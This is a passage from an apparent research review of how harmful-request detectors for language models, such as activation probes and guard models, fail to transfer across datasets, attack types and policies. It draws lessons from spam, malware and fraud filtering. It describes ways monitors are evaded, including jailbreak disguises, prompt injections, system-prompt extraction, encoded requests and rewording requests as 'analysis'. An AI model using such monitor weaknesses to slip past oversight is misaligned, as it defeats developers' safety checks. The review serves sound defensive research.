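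On SOREL-20M, the addition cut the true-positive rate from 14.8% to 0.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is too low to be useful. Performance fell less for other types of classifier, but the best one trained with ERMDS reached an AUROC of only 0.85, compared with 0.95 for the best one trained without it. Vieira and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between ERMDS and the other datasets, but they did not test that explanation, for instance by adding the same number of ordinary files from the same source.

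The datasets' dates again don't explain the results. Both classifiers did very well on TRITIUM, which is newer than EMBER and BODMAS, but did badly at low false-positive rates on SOREL-20M, which covers much the same years as EMBER.

Anthropic did something similar when it disguised some of the training prompts for its weapons classifiers. The malware classifier's AUROC on the developer's own data was the same to three decimal places with and without the disguised files, so a test on such data can miss the damage. This result doesn't show that Anthropic's practice is harmful, since a language model processes text very differently from decision trees that use file headers.

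### What adaptation recovered

Spam researchers worked early on the problem of adapting a shared filter to individual users. The organisers of the 2006 ECML/PKDD Discovery Challenge, a contest at a European machine learning conference, asked for personalised spam filters and for methods that generalise across related tasks (Bickel, 2006, *ECML-PKDD Discovery Challenge 2006*). Their set-up encouraged semi-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled messages as well as labelled ones. *A semi-supervised Spam mail detector* (Pfahringer) describes one successful entry. Zien reported in a talk at the contest workshop that such methods could do extremely well on the contest data if they dealt with the mismatch between the data sources (Zien, 2006, *Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines and Application to Spam Filtering*).

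Bickel and Scheffer (2006), in *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples*, adapted spam filtering to individual inboxes without requiring users to label any email. Their method uses public labelled email, corrects for how it differs from a user's unlabelled inbox, and starts each new account from what it has learned from other users. It beat both a single filter for everyone and a separate filter for each user.

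This success depended on inboxes full of spam. *Improving Spam Detection Based on Structural Similarity*, a paper from the same period, puts spam at about 83% of incoming email. A few thousand unlabelled messages from such an inbox contain many examples of the spam its owner receives. If 1 message in 100,000 is harmful, a few thousand unlabelled messages will probably contain no harmful ones, so a misuse detector can learn from them only about harmless users.

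Payment fraud is closer to misuse in this respect. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) measured how much Belgian in-person card payments changed over 92 days in 2015. For each pair of days, they trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day to predict which day a payment came from. Ben-David and colleagues use the same kind of test to estimate the distance between domains. The days fell into four groups: working days, Saturdays, Sundays with public holidays, and school holidays.

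The changes they found came mostly from ordinary shoppers, who make almost all the payments. When the researchers gave a fraud detector the type of day as an extra feature, the area under its precision–recall curve rose from 0.199 to 0.204 on average, but fell in two of the five test weeks. This area summarises precision across all detection rates, and a perfect detector scores 1. A large distance between two sets of traffic may therefore be a very poor predictor of whether a detector will miss more harm. A misuse detector's traffic would likewise change when university terms begin.

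Lebichot, Verhelst and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer Learning Strategies for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, give the most detailed account of how many labels a detector needs to adapt. Some of the same researchers had earlier adapted a detector from online to in-person payments. In this study, they adapted one from online payments in one European country to online payments in a neighbouring country. They had about 143 million transactions from the first country, with a fraud rate of 0.13%, and 60 million from the second, with a rate of 0.21%.

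They compared 15 methods while varying how many labels from the second country each could use, from all of them to fewer than five. They treated every unlabelled transaction as genuine, which is nearly always right when fraud is so rare. They scored each method mainly by the number of compromised cards among its first 100 alerts each day, because the card company's investigators could check about that many.

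The worst method was to reuse the first country's neural network unchanged. When labels were very scarce, the best method was a naive Bayes classifier that had also learned only from the first country, but with each feature converted to its rank within its own country. A payment of €200 might be larger than 95% of payments in one country and 80% in another, and ranking puts both countries on the same scale without needing fraud labels. The neural network still did poorly with ranked features, so the simpler classifier must have helped too.

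As labels became plentiful, methods trained on data from both countries performed best. Once all the labels were available, the first country's data added little, since a set of decision trees trained on the second country alone did about as well as the best transfer methods using such trees. Lebichot and colleagues recommend averaging the naive Bayes score with that of a classifier trained on both countries, and giving the two-country classifier more weight as labels accumulate. They also tried domain-adversarial training, which pushes a network towards features that do not reveal the domain, but it was not among the methods they recommended.

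*Transfer Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Siblini, Coter and colleagues, 2021), a report on the same project, puts the combined method's gain at around 15% over moving the old detector without adaptation. The report does not compare this gain with the loss from changing countries, so it is unclear how much of the lost performance the method recovered. The researchers were integrating the combined method into the payment company's production system.

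When the second country had almost no labels, the best method needed only the first country's labels and unlabelled data from the second, which is encouraging for misuse detectors. But the two countries' transactions had the same 23 features, such as the amount, and a plot of the most informative ones showed that fraud looked similar in both. A ranked payment amount means roughly the same thing in two countries, while it is much less obvious which features of a ransomware request and a nerve-agent request could be put on a common scale.

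### Which features lasted

Spammers could change words more easily than any other feature. They misspelled words typical of spam, split them with symbols, hid random text in the background of an email, or moved the whole message into an image. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which replacing words with synonyms, adding words typical of legitimate mail, and spacing out words typical of spam each got spam past a Bayesian filter. The recipient could still read the message, so the spammer lost little by making these changes.

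Some spam tricks disappeared and later returned. In an archive the review examined, image attachments became more common from 2010 to 2012, fell to 0.06% of spam by 2017, and returned by 2019. A developer who dropped image features in 2017 because they no longer helped would soon have needed them again. In 2005, Delany and colleagues proposed that a filter should regularly choose new features and add its recent mistakes to its examples. *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (2018) suggests tracking such changes by training filters on historical spam and following the weights they give to each feature.

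Links between accounts should be harder to disguise than wording. *Improving Spam Detection Based on Structural Similarity* proposes identifying spammers by the lists of people they write to, since a spammer can reword a message more easily than find new recipients. The method still needs an ordinary spam filter to label past senders before it can classify new ones, so if that filter has learned a shortcut, its errors will pass into the labels.

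Malware researchers often make a similar case for detecting malware by its behaviour. *Trident* (2026) notes that attackers can manipulate the static features of a file, such as its strings and headers, more easily than other features. Static detection remains attractive because watching a program run takes time and requires a carefully isolated computer.

However, features that sound closer to behaviour do not always stay accurate longer. MaMaDroid summarises how functions in an app call one another, while DREBIN uses a long list of simpler features from a quick scan of the app. In Pendlebury and colleagues' realistic test, MaMaDroid's score fell much further than DREBIN's. A neural network that used DREBIN's features scored 0.64 over the two test years, slightly above DREBIN's 0.58, although DREBIN did better in the first few months. How long a detector stays accurate thus depends on the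 classifier as well as the features. MaMaDroid works out the calls from the code without running the app, so its decline is not evidence against features recorded while a program runs.

The case for using links and behaviour is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning about what attackers can easily change than on measurements. None of these studies tracks words, behaviour and links between accounts in the same system over several years. For a chatbot, the comparable signals might be several accounts that share a payment card, or a user who rewords a request each time the model refuses it. Such signals could hold across hazards because they don't depend on subject matter. A curious student may also reword a refused question, so these signals, like any other feature, would need to be tested on harmless users.

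### From spam filters to language-model moderation

OpenAI used some of these methods in content moderation. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for detecting sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI used domain-adversarial training to narrow the gap between the training data and production traffic, and active learning to find rare kinds of harmful content.

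In active learning, the current detector helps choose which messages people should label. The benefit can be very large when harm is rare. If 1 message in 100,000 is harmful, labelling 10,000 random messages will find 0.1 harmful ones on average. If the detector can pick out a group in which 1 message in 100 is harmful, labelling 10,000 messages from that group will find 100 on average.

The detector's shortcuts also affect which messages people label. If a detector relies on hazard vocabulary and selects the messages with the highest scores, people will label many messages with that vocabulary and few attacks phrased in other ways. Selecting messages with uncertain scores helps only if those disguised attacks are among them, and the detector may give the attacks confidently low scores.

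Markov and colleagues report that their approach works for many content taxonomies and produces better classifiers than off-the-shelf models. They trained the system on a broad set of categories, so this result concerns how well the whole procedure adapts to other ways of dividing up harmful content. It doesn't show whether a detector trained only on harassment, for example, would recognise self-harm.

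### Limits of the analogy

Fraud detection differs from AI misuse detection most in the number of confirmed cases. The fraud rates that Lebichot and colleagues report imply about 186,000 fraudulent transactions in the first country and 126,000 in the second within six months. Cardholders notice payments they did not make, and investigators check the alerts. An AI company that flags a conversation about nerve agents rarely learns what the user meant to do, and attempts at mass-casualty attacks are so rare that almost no confirmed examples exist. The company's labels are mostly expert judgements about text, which experts or language models often wrote for the purpose.

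The test with fewer than five labels is therefore the part of the fraud study most relevant to catastrophic misuse. Even in that test, the researchers could tell that naive Bayes had done best only because they had a large labelled test set from the new country. A developer with five real examples of a new hazard could not make that comparison reliably. Scams and routine cybercrime are more like payment fraud, because they are common and some victims report them.

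The consequences of errors also differ between domains. A fraud team that can check 100 alerts a day wants as many of them as possible to be right, but a detector can do well on that measure while missing most fraud. This is tolerable when each undetected fraud costs a limited sum. For biological weapons, a single miss could matter more than thousands of false alarms, so the method whose first 100 alerts are most accurate may be the wrong one to deploy.

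Spammers also have to work in bulk, since few recipients respond. Their campaigns leave repeated templates and long lists of recipients, which a filter can learn from after the first few messages. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only one successful conversation, so there may be no campaign to recognise and none of the links between accounts that expose a spammer.

A more basic limit is that these studies test detectors only on new datasets or new disguises within a single hazard. The results give reason to doubt a high score on a detector's own data, but they cannot show whether what a filter learns from spam would help it detect fraud.

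The published record is also incomplete. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett recommended spam as a testbed because researchers could share it easily, whereas he knew of no public dataset of real fraudulent transactions. Misuse data are at least as sensitive, because a realistic set of weapons requests could be dangerous to publish. Even for spam, companies such as Google and Microsoft seldom publish details of their filters for fear of helping spammers, as Jáñez-Martino and colleagues note. These companies' filters may transfer better than the simple ones that researchers can test in public.

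## Experiments that change the wording or the harm and hold the other fixed

When a spam filter fails on another company's mail, it is hard to tell why, because the topics, senders, phrasing and share of spam have usually all changed at once. Researchers can run a cleaner test by editing the messages. A detector that responds to intent should stop flagging a request when they remove the harm and keep the wording, but should still flag it when they change the wording and keep the harm.

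Changing the wording while holding the harm fixed exposed a well-known fault in classifiers of abusive comments. In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit showed that a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences in which people described themselves as gay. The word "gay" was much more common in the abusive training comments than in the harmless ones. The team measured the fault by putting different identity terms into the same template sentences, and reduced it by adding harmless text containing those terms to the training data.

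### Probes on unfamiliar prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a series of such tests on activation probes in *False Sense of Security*, published in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics venue, in July 2026. Their probe is a support vector machine that uses the model's last-layer activations at the last token of a prompt. They tested it on seven models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters.

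They began with the usual test, in which the training and test prompts come from the same two datasets, one harmful and one harmless. Accuracy was above 98%. They then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested these probes on harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench and harmless prompts from Dolly. Across all seven models, the probes detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts. The table shows the share of each test set that the probes flagged, for the largest model in each family.

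| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

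In five of the six rows, the probe flagged HarmBench less often than it flagged harmless prompts from Dolly. This may be because the two harmful training sets consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. A probe could have learned to flag questions and pass instructions, in which case it would miss nearly everything in HarmBench and AdvBench, which are also mostly instructions. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

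They report accuracy but not AUROC. A probe can rank prompts well and still fail at its old threshold, so low detection alone does not show that the ranking is poor. But the false alarms on Dolly limit how good the ranking can be. With Llama 3.1 70B and ForbiddenQuestions, the probe flagged 5.4% of Dolly and 0.4% of AdvBench, so at any false-positive rate up to 5.4% it catches at most 0.4% of AdvBench. A lower threshold might catch many more attacks, but only by flagging more than 5.4% of Dolly.

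Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers that count single words or runs of two or three words. On familiar data these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and most scored above 95%. Counting words is therefore enough to do well on the usual test, so the probes' 98% is unimpressive. The probes may not have relied on the same words, though, since two classifiers can reach similar accuracy in different ways.

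### Removing the harm and keeping the sentence

For the substitution test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms in harmful prompts with harmless ones, while keeping the grammar and the number of words. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and on harmless ones from Alpaca or Dolly, then tested the probes on the rewritten prompts. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless, depending on the model and datasets.

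The rewritten prompts are all meant to be harmless, but the probes raised false alarms on 63% to 92% of them. Wang and colleagues describe this result as a collapse in accuracy, which here means the share of prompts labelled harmless, so the low figures don't show that the probes missed harmful requests. In the caption to the same results, they write that accuracy on the rewritten prompts stays high, apparently because the probes kept labelling them as harmful.

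GPT-4o then rewrote the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench with different phrasing and sentence structure but the same meaning. The share that the probes correctly classified as harmless rose to between 83% and 100%. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, with Alpaca as the harmless training set.

| Content | Original sentence form | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Nearly all flagged | No result |
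| Harmless | 79% flagged | 4% flagged |

The bottom row is good evidence that these probes relied on form, because the flag rate fell by 75 percentage points even though paraphrasing was meant to keep the content the same. Some of the fall may have another cause, since paraphrasing probably also corrected odd phrases such as "make a bread".

Without a test on harmful paraphrases, high accuracy on harmless ones does not show that the probe had begun to judge content correctly. A probe might label any prompt in an unfamiliar form as harmless, and it would then pass a paraphrased request for bomb instructions as readily as one for a bread recipe. This is plausible because probes trained on other data detect HarmBench and AdvBench prompts poorly.

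The training data made such failures likely. Each probe was trained on one harmful source and one harmless source, so its training data contained no harmless requests written in the style of AdvBench. The rule "anything in this style is harmful" therefore fitted the data almost perfectly. The same kind of probe might behave differently if its training data included harmless requests in that style.

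Final punctuation alone can reveal which dataset a prompt came from. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, while almost no Alpaca prompt had any final punctuation. A rule based on this difference separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Wang and colleagues do not mention removing punctuation, and a probe on the last token could easily detect it. However, two of their harmful datasets, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, had no final punctuation in Llorente-Saguer's copies. The rewritten versions of those prompts also caused many false alarms, so the probes must have used other cues as well.

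### Harmless questions with alarming words

XSTest is a set of prompts that tests whether a model refuses too much. It includes 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as one asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts and concluded that the probes relied on trigger words.

That conclusion needs a comparison they did not make. XSTest consists mostly of short questions, so a probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful would flag many of them whatever words they contained. Testing the same questions with the alarming words replaced would show whether the probe responds to those words or to the question format.

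*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports a very different result on the same 250 prompts. Schwarz trained probes for five models on AdvBench and Alpaca, with final punctuation removed, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate sample of AdvBench prompts. The probes flagged at most 1.2% of the XSTest prompts. A classifier based on word counts flagged 4.8%, and one based on counts of short character strings flagged 0.8%. Classifiers this simple can hardly distinguish harmless uses of "kill", such as killing a program, from harmful ones, so they may have passed the XSTest prompts only because those prompts look unlike AdvBench. The false-positive rate on XSTest, whether low or high, is therefore weak evidence about whether a detector responds to intent or to trigger words.

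Deleting words from the prompts tests the role of vocabulary more directly. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of linear probes from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several models. This is strong evidence that the probes depended on those words. An AUROC below 0.10 means that harmful prompts scored below harmless ones more than 90% of the time, whereas a probe with no usable signal would have an AUROC of about 0.5. If most of the deleted words were typical of harmful prompts, the probes may have scored the remaining text of those prompts as unusually harmless. Deleting words also produces broken sentences of a kind the model rarely processes, which could distort the activations.

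### Whether the activations contain a better signal

A failed probe doesn't show that a model's activations lack information about harm, because a probe is only one way of using them. Wang and colleagues tested several alternatives, training probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models with data from Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval. Detection on AdvBench was poor at every layer, ranging from 23% to 46%. The middle layer did best for two models and the last layer for the third.

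Changing the type of classifier helped little. On Gemma 3 4B, logistic regression and a small neural network were as accurate as the original probe on familiar data, but they also classified only about 23% to 30% of the rewritten harmless prompts as harmless. Probes on models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, did about as badly as probes on the tuned versions. All of these tests used the same kind of training data, which is the most likely source of the problem.

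The models themselves did far better when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was malicious. Three models, with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, flagged 96.5% to 99.8% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench and almost none of those in Alpaca and Dolly. The models must therefore compute something that separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, but a linear probe may not be able to read it at the last token of the prompt. Wang and colleagues do not report how the models judged the rewritten prompts, which are the hardest cases.

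The researchers also plotted the activations in two dimensions, and the harmful prompts overlapped with their harmless rewrites. They used principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which the activations vary most, so the plot could miss a difference in harm that lies along a direction with little overall variation. Llorente-Saguer's measurements suggest that this is a real possibility. Across 12 models, the direction that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was nearly perpendicular (about 82 degrees) to the main direction of variation among harmless prompts.

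Llorente-Saguer's probes also transferred much better. They were trained on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, using each activation's highest value across all tokens at a layer chosen on separate data. The table shows their average AUROC on harmful datasets not used in training.

| Harmful test set | Against harmless Alpaca | Against harmless XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
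| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

These results show that poor transfer is not inevitable, but they do not show which difference from Wang and colleagues' method was responsible, because the training data, layer, way of combining tokens, treatment of punctuation and measure of success all differed. HarmBench and JailbreakBench are also close to AdvBench in style, since all three consist largely of short, direct requests for well-known kinds of harm.

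Llorente-Saguer also tested versions of the models from which other people had removed the refusal mechanism, and the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.003. The models could apparently still represent a request as harmful when they were no longer disposed to refuse it, which makes it less likely that the probes merely detected a plan to refuse.

### The same harm in a different form

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) reversed the substitution test in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, keeping the harm fixed and changing the form. They trained a probe on plain text and tested it, without retraining, on encoded requests. When the model could not read the encoding, the AUROC was about 0.60, close to guessing. Once the model could read it, the AUROC rose as high as 0.9885, compared with 0.999 on plain text.

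The encoded requests did not contain the spellings from the training data, so the probe must have used something the model computed from the meaning of the text, rather than matching strings of characters. The probe's poor result on text the model could not read supports this, because the encoding was the same in both cases and only the model's ability to read it had changed.

The result is less informative about intent. A model that decodes a message probably represents its words and subject much as it would if the message were in plain text, so a probe that responded to any mention of a dangerous topic could also pass this test. The test would need encoded hard negatives, such as a harmless question about the same dangerous substance, to show whether the probe can distinguish purpose from topic.

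*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) identified a direction associated with harm at each layer of a model and measured how closely a prompt's last-token activations pointed along it. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful prompts scored near zero up to about the eighth layer, then rose steadily through the middle layers and ended clearly positive. Harmless prompts showed no consistent rise. The researchers report the same pattern in four model families and after paraphrasing, which suggests that at least some of the signal does not depend on exact wording. Like the encoding result, this does not show whether the signal tracks a prompt's purpose or its topic.

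### Matched harmful and harmless requests

Schwarz tested this distinction with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. One might ask for help deploying a piece of malware, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every one.

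He applied the probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca to these pairs without any changes. The table compares their results on a broad test of unused AdvBench prompts and harmless XSTest prompts with their results on his main set of 70 pairs. Ranges cover the five models, or the two types of text-only classifier.

| Measure | Broad test | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of activation probes | 0.996–0.999 | 0.70–0.86 |
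| AUROC of word and character counts | 0.976–0.987 | 0.54–0.57 |
| True-positive rate of activation probes | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| False-positive rate of activation probes | 0–1.2% | 69–99% |

The probes kept their high detection rate only by also flagging most of the legitimate requests. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests, far more than the near-zero false alarms one would have expected based on the broad test.

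The probes had learned something beyond vocabulary, since they reached an AUROC of at least 0.70 on the matched pairs, where word and character counts were barely better than guessing. Within a pair, the probes gave the harmful request the higher score 83% to 93% of the time. Topic seems to have had a large effect on the score and intent a smaller one. For example, suppose a harmful malware request scores 9 and its harmless partner scores 8, while a harmful fraud request scores 6 and its partner scores 5. The ranking is right within both pairs, but any threshold that catches the fraud request also flags the harmless malware request.

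Moving the threshold did not fully fix these probes. Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs and tested them on the others. The average of the false-positive rate and the share of harmful requests missed was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. He also trained three other kinds of classifier on the same activations. With thresholds set on the original training sources, they flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

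Classifiers trained on some of the matched pairs did much better. On three of the models, they reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.995 on the remaining pairs and 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets of pairs that Schwarz built separately. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate nearly all the pairs, but the classifiers had not learned to use it from the original training.

This recovery does not clearly show that the classifiers had learned intent. Word-count classifiers trained on the matched pairs also did well, with an AUROC of about 0.95 on the main set, and adding activations to text-only classifiers did not measurably improve them. Words that describe the requested action, such as "deploy" or "analyse", may have separated the two groups. These words could indicate intent, or they could be word choices typical of the language models that drafted the pairs. An attacker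 who learned to ask for an "analysis" might get past either kind of classifier.

Schwarz also got better results without matched pairs by training probes on about 3,000 more varied requests, covering 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, with a method that adjusts for how activations normally vary together. The improvement could come from the data or the method, because he changed both. On the main set, these probes had an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974. With thresholds set on other requests from the same collection, they and a similar method caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On his other sets of pairs, detection was lower, at 56% to 91%.

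The pairs have weaknesses. Schwarz had another language model check them, and it agreed with 94% of his labels but rated the two requests as having the same form in only 72% of the pairs. No second person labelled the pairs, and none came from real users. They can show what a probe confuses, but not how often it would make such mistakes in ordinary traffic.

*The Illusion of Intent* proposes training on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. In a small pilot, this made probes considerably more accurate on such pairs. Developers used a similar method to correct toxicity classifiers, adding harmless examples that contained words the classifiers had wrongly learned to treat as signs of toxicity.

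### Changing the rule and keeping the request

Whether a request is allowed also depends on the operator's rules, so a test can keep the text of a case the same and change only the rule. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* for detectors that check whether conduct complies with written rules on subjects such as data protection and finance. They studied compliance, not misuse, but some of the guard models they tested are also used to flag harmful requests.

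They built 200 sets of four cases, combining two rules with two scenarios in each set. In a simplified example, one rule requires a company to delete data within 90 days, and the other requires it to keep data for at least 90 days. Keeping data for 400 days breaks only the first rule, while deleting it after 30 days breaks only the second. Each rule and each scenario appears once with a violation and once without, so a detector cannot succeed by looking at only the rule or only the scenario.

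| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 |
| Activation probes trained on other compliance cases | 0.50–0.54 |
| Latent Policy Guard, which receives the rule | 0.535 |
| Best probe trained on these cases | 0.67 |
| Language model answering with one token | 0.507 |
| The same model reasoning step by step | 0.849 |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard have fixed categories and did not receive the rule, so they could not have succeeded. The result for Latent Policy Guard is more worrying because its developers designed it to apply whatever policy an operator supplies. In a separate test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the rule that a case had broken with one that permitted the same conduct. The guard model changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, though it correctly identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time.

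A misuse detector with the same weakness would be hard to adapt to a new policy. If an operator edited the policy text to allow authorised security testing, for example, the detector might still flag nearly the same requests as before. The operator could catch this before release by comparing the detector's decisions on identical requests under the old and new policies.

The step-by-step result shows that a language model can solve many of these cases when it can compare the rule with the facts before answering. It got all four cases right in 74% of the sets, compared with 6% for guessing. Sadhu and colleagues ran that test on only 40 of the 200 sets, with a single prompt, and the step-by-step answers took more computing power than one-token answers. A developer could limit the extra computation by using the reasoning model only as the last stage of a cascade.

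## Experiments that hold out whole datasets and attack types

Editing prompts shows which cues a detector uses, but not how often those cues will mislead it on data from other sources. Researchers can measure that by leaving a whole dataset out of training and testing the detector on it, although this reveals less about why the detector makes errors.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained activation probes on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. The harmful prompts include direct requests for harm, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password from a model, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. The harmless prompts include everyday instructions and emails from Enron.

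Only the direct requests and jailbreaks involve a user who wants help with something harmful. In an injection attack, the user is usually the victim. The two datasets of direct requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, together have 920 prompts, less than 1% of the total, so the overall results mostly concern other attacks and harmless text.

In the main experiment, the probe was a logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B's final-layer activations at the last token of the user's message. Fomin first evaluated it by five-fold cross-validation. He shuffled the prompts, divided them into five parts, and tested on each part after training on the other four. Almost every test prompt therefore had similar prompts from its own dataset in the training data.

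For the leave-one-dataset-out test, he merged one small dataset into a very similar one, which left 17. He trained a probe on 16 of them and scored every prompt in the one left out. After doing this for all 17, he pooled the scores and computed a single AUROC. The table shows the results for the four main models.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
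| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the detector scored a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one in about 1 of 250 comparisons under cross-validation, but in about 1 of 11 when the prompts came from a dataset not used in training. A partial test on Llama 3.3 70B gave an AUROC of 0.910, which is also about 1 in 11, so a larger model alone did not solve the problem.

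The pooled AUROC may exaggerate how badly the probes rank prompts, because it compares scores from 17 different probes. If one probe scores every prompt slightly higher than the others do, the pooled figure falls even when each probe ranks its own test set well. But the ranking was still poor on some data. Fomin also computed separate AUROCs for the six datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, and these ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

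The other 11 datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless. Because the source of these prompts determines their label, training strongly favors probes that recognize the source. This doesn't explain the whole gap, since the average gap was still 12.5 points on five of the six mixed datasets. Fomin excluded the sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of its prompts are harmful.

### Large differences between datasets

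Results vary widely around the average across datasets. The table shows the share of each dataset's prompts that the Llama 3.1 8B probe classified correctly, at a threshold of 0.5, when that dataset was held out of training.

| Dataset left out | Contents | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | Direct harmful requests | 42.8% |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks, 91% harmful | 78.6% |
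| InjecAgent | Injections in the output of software tools | 98.9% |
| BIPIA | Injections in emails, code and tables | 63.1% |
| Dolly | Harmless instructions | 99.6% |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 82.6% |

The probe missed 9% of AdvBench but 57% of HarmBench, although the two look like the same kind of data. Part of the difference may come from what HarmBench counts as harmful. About a quarter of its text prompts ask for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, and these prompts barely resemble requests for a weapon or a scam.

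Detection also depended on which token's activations the probe read. When Fomin read them at the very end of the prompt template, detection rose to 65% on HarmBench but fell from 71% to 29% on LLMail, a dataset of injections in emails. A developer who chose the token by testing on only one of these datasets would have made the probe worse on the other.

Results for one model did not carry over to another either. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, but the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

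Some of these errors come from the choice of threshold. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the mixed datasets, and a developer would need labelled examples from the new source to find it. *Gate AI*, a 2026 evaluation of a commercial detector, applies one threshold, chosen to give a false-positive rate of at most 1%, to all 16 of its benchmarks instead of tuning one for each.

### Removing a whole attack type

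When Fomin left out AdvBench, HarmBench stayed in the training data, and vice versa, so the probe always had some examples of direct requests to learn from. In a harder test, he removed every dataset in a category at once.

| Category | Correct, one dataset removed | Correct, whole category removed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
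| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Detection of direct requests fell by 26.5 points, while detection of the other two kinds of attack hardly changed. The drop is surprising because many jailbreaks disguise a harmful request. One prompt in WildJailbreak, for instance, has two fictional bots discuss how to produce botulinum toxin. A probe that had learned to recognise the harmful purpose in such prompts should also have detected direct requests. The result suggests the probe relied partly on the disguise.

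Training on more data from the same category sometimes lowered detection. Detection on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also removed the other two injection datasets from the training data.

These categories are types of attack, not hazard domains. AdvBench and HarmBench each cover many hazards, including weapons, cybercrime and fraud. Removing both from training removes one way of asking for help, but the remaining jailbreaks can concern the same hazards. The drop to 44.6% is therefore not an estimate of how a detector trained on cyberattacks would perform on requests about chemical weapons.

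A similar test on a narrower problem found almost no drop. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its operator. When trained on three families of attack and tested on the fourth, it caught 99.98% of attacks on average and raised no false alarms. But all four families have the same goal, and the harmless prompts for training and testing came from one pool, so the detector could have done well by recognising familiar harmless prompts and flagging everything else.

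### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as role-play or text in a foreign language. Fomin trained a probe on these features and measured how much each feature's weight depended on any single dataset. His retention measure for feature j is

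r_j = the minimum over datasets i of w_j^(−i) / w_j,

where w_j is the feature's weight when all the datasets are in training, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out.

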